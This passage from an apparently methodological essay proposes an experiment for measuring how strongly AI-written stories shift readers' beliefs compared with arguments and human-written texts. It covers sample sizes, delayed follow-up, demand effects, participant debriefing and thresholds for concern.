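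These statements should be hidden among others. Appel and Richter did this in their 2007 experiment on whether fiction gains influence over time. They told 81 participants that the study was about reading experiences and gave them a 19-page story about a kidnapping, or a control story of the same length. Characters in the kidnapping story made claims about 16 factual matters, such as whether exercise strengthens the heart. Half of the claims were true and half false, and a second version reversed each claim. The questionnaire mixed 16 statements about these matters with 16 unrelated ones.

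In the design proposed here, the unrelated statements can come from the other issues. Someone who reads about hospitals also rates statements about library fees and school starting times, and so serves as an extra control for those issues. This makes the questionnaire only slightly longer, but it requires that no text bear on more than one issue.

Readers should answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On a short scale, people who start near the top have no room to move, and the effect looks smaller than it is. Ashkinaze and colleagues switched to 0–100 sliders in their second experiment for this reason. Choosing statements that people in a pilot study rate near the middle also helps. It's also worth asking how certain readers are of each answer, as Appel and Richter did, because a story might make someone less sure of an opinion without changing it.

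Participants can say they support a cause without being willing to act on it, so it helps to measure behaviour too. They could decide how much of a one-pound bonus to give to a charity that drives rural patients to hospital, or whether to sign a real petition. Whether someone donates or signs is a yes-or-no measure, which is less sensitive than a rating. With 800 participants per group, the evaluation could detect a rise in the share who donate from 20% to about 26%, but probably not a smaller one.

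Transportation and counterarguing should be secondary measures that may help explain a result. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe argues that researchers should define a kind of message by its own features rather than by its effects on people. By that rule, a story that fails to absorb its readers still counts as a story, and an evaluator who removed stories with low transportation scores would test only the successful ones. Questions about absorption and objections should come after the questions about beliefs, because asking people whether they disagreed with a story's message reveals that it had one.

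### Measuring again after a month

The evaluator should contact readers again after about four weeks. Earlier experiments suggest that part of a story's effect will have faded by then, and a lasting change in belief matters more than one that disappears within a day.

Asking people the same questions twice can make an effect seem more durable than it is, because some will remember their first answer and repeat it. Appel and Richter avoided this by asking half of their participants about their beliefs immediately and the other half two weeks later, but this halves the number of readers at each point. A method that needs fewer readers is to write four statements for each position, then ask each reader about a random two straight after reading and the other two a month later.

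Some participants will not return for the delayed measurement. All 81 of Appel and Richter's participants returned, but that was a small study at a university. In the 14 studies that Oschatz and Marker combined, the immediate measurements covered 2,834 people and the delayed ones 2,459, which is 13% fewer. Losing people evenly from every group mainly reduces precision. If more people drop out after reading an argument than after reading a story, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, so the evaluator should report the dropout rate for each group.

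### Pretests, and readers who guess the purpose

A pretest reduces the number of readers needed by about 800 per group, but it may also reveal what the study is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision Without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared six experimental designs in several studies and found that asking people the same questions before and after made results more precise without distorting them. This is reassuring, but it comes from political survey experiments, where the subject is often obvious anyway. A pretest could reveal more in a study that uses a story about a father and daughter, where the subject is less obvious.

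To reduce the risk, the evaluator can present the pretest as an opinion survey on many subjects and invite the same people to a reading study a week or more later. The first experiment in *Empowering Stories* had a similar gap, and 88 of the 94 people who took the pretest came back. Dropout at this stage cannot make the groups differ if the evaluator assigns texts only to people who return.

Giving some readers no pretest has little power to show whether the pretest distorts the results. If a fifth of the 800 readers in each group skipped it, the experiment could detect a distortion only if it changed the effect of the stories by about 0.33, which is more than the entire effect of most stories. The delay and the unrelated questions are a better use of effort.

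Readers may still guess the purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. This could bias the comparison between arguments and stories, because the purpose of a story is often less obvious. The argument will look more persuasive than it is if readers try to be helpful, and less persuasive if they resent being pushed.

At the end, the evaluator should ask participants, in an open question, what they think the study was about. The answers show how well each form conceals its purpose. The main analysis should not exclude people who guessed correctly, because reading an argument makes a correct guess more likely. Excluding them would remove more people from the argument groups than from the story groups, and the groups would no longer be alike.

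A more direct check is to have a small random group read the control story, then tell them that the researchers expect people to become more favourable to small hospitals. Any shift in their answers must come from the hint. If the hint moves answers by only one point and the AI-written story moves them by six, participants guessing what the researchers want can't explain the story's whole effect.

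### Stories people choose, and stories that continue

The main experiment assigns everyone a text, so it cannot measure how many readers a story would attract. It may also overstate the story's effect on those readers. Rahmani and colleagues cite research in which the same story had a stronger effect in a laboratory-like setting than in the field.

A separate experiment can measure a story's appeal and its effect together by randomising which texts people are offered and letting them choose what to read. Each participant sees the titles and opening lines of five texts and may read any of them, or none. Four are the same for everyone. The fifth is a story about hospitals for one group, an argument about hospitals for another and an unrelated story for a third. Later, everyone answers the questions about hospitals, including people who never opened the fifth text.

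Suppose 40% of people choose the story and it moves them by 5 points, while 15% choose the argument and it moves them by 6. Averaged over everyone who received the offer, the effects are

story: 0.40 × 5 = 2.0 points

argument: 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 points

The argument persuades its readers more, but offering the story has more than twice the overall effect because more people choose to read it. Evaluators should compare everyone who was offered each text, including those who didn't read it, because people who choose a story about a hospital differ from those who choose an argument about one. This preserves the random assignment but makes the measured effects smaller, so detecting the 2-point effect of offering the story would take about 1,400 people per group, even with a pretest.

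Repeated exposure also needs a separate experiment. Over two weeks, one group could read five stories supporting the same position, a second could read one such story and four unrelated ones, and a third could read five unrelated stories. All three groups spend the same amount of time reading, so any difference between them comes from the number of persuasive stories. A serial in five episodes would also be worth testing, because its readers have longer to become attached to the characters.

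### Protecting the participants

A successful evaluation changes people's beliefs without their noticing the attempt. *Ethical Implications of Story Domain, Teller, and Receiver*, a paper on storytelling in marketing, argues that stories raise serious ethical questions because they suspend disbelief, have lasting effects and cause involuntary emotional reactions. The same concerns apply to a research study, and researchers also have a duty to their participants.

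Before participants consent, they should know that they will read a text and give their opinions, that AI wrote some of the texts in the study, and that the researchers will explain the full purpose at the end. The researchers can withhold the hypothesis without lying about it.

Debriefing should identify the real author, say which events are invented, state the belief the text was meant to encourage and give the best evidence on both sides. Corrections seldom remove a false belief completely, so debriefing cannot make a harmful topic safe. The evaluator should choose issues on which reasonable people disagree and where a slight change of opinion would harm nobody. School starting times are a suitable topic, but vaccines, suicide, ethnic groups and any vote in the coming months are not. Every factual claim in the texts should be true, even though the characters are invented. Appel and Richter's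 story included false claims about health, but an evaluation can measure persuasion without false claims.

Debriefing people on the first day would spoil the follow-up measurement a month later, but waiting leaves some of them with a false idea of who wrote the text, and those who drop out might never learn the truth. The evaluator can reduce the harm by sending the debriefing to everyone when the study closes, whether or not they answered the follow-up, and by asking an ethics committee to approve the delay in advance. People who withdraw should receive the debriefing at once.

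An evaluation that uses harmless topics may overstate how easily stories can change views on topics people care about more. If people care little about school starting times, for example, a story may shift their views on that subject more easily than their views on abortion. The evaluator has to accept this limit and state it.

### A one-page specification

The numbers below assume t = 0.15 and a pretest that correlates at 0.7 with later answers.

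| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Main question | How far do the model's stories move beliefs, compared with an unrelated AI story? |
| Question that sets the sample size | Are the model's stories more persuasive than its arguments? |
| Positions | 25 harmless issues, both sides of each, some familiar and some not |
| Main groups | AI story, AI argument, human story and human argument, each a best effort of 600 to 800 words |
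| Additional groups | Matched AI story and matched AI argument from one fact sheet; unrelated AI story |
| Texts | 50 per group, 350 in all, using the first draft that meets the brief |
| Readers | 1,600 in each main group and 800 in each additional group, 8,800 in all, with one text per person |
| Authorship label | In the main groups, none for half of readers, AI for a quarter and human for a quarter, regardless of the real author |
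| Pretest | At least a week earlier, within a general opinion survey |
| Main outcome | Agreement with story-consistent beliefs, from 0 to 100, hidden among statements on other issues |
| Other outcomes | Donation or petition, certainty, transportation, counterarguing, guesses about the purpose |
| Follow-up | Four weeks later, with statements the reader has not seen since the pretest |
| Analysis | Registered in advance; treats both texts and readers as samples; reports each effect with its interval and plots results by issue |
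| Ethics | Committee approval, true facts, no live votes, debriefing for everyone |

*Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design* recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals instead of statistical significance alone, and the analysis follows this advice. The paper also recommends replication, which here means repeating the evaluation with new texts as well as new readers. The evaluator should save the model's exact version, its settings and every prompt, since a developer may change or withdraw the model within months.

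### What would count as a warning sign

The evaluator should decide before the experiment which results would cause concern. AI-written stories will almost certainly have some effect on beliefs, because ordinary human stories do, so an effect of 0.25 compared with an unrelated story would not be alarming in itself. The result would be alarming if the whole confidence interval lay above 0.35, the upper end of the average effects for human stories. With the design above, that requires an estimate of about 0.43, or 11 points out of 100.

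Developers and governments mostly test arguments, so if the model's stories proved clearly more persuasive than its arguments, those tests would underestimate how persuasive the model can be. The result would be more worrying if readers seldom recognised that the stories were meant to persuade them, if most of the effect remained after a month, or if labelling the stories as AI-written did not reduce it, because each of these would weaken a defence that people might otherwise rely on.

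Change over time may be the most informative result. The evaluator can repeat the experiment with each new model, using the same human-written stories as a baseline. If only the AI stories become more persuasive, that suggests the models are improving. If the human stories also become more persuasive, the readers or the issues have probably changed.

A result close to zero is reassuring only if the experiment was precise enough to find a difference. Suppose the stories beat the arguments by 0.02. With 50 texts and 800 pretested readers per group, the confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.11, which rules out a large advantage for stories. With one story and one argument, each tested on 500 readers without a pretest, the interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.45, which is compatible with almost anything researchers have found.
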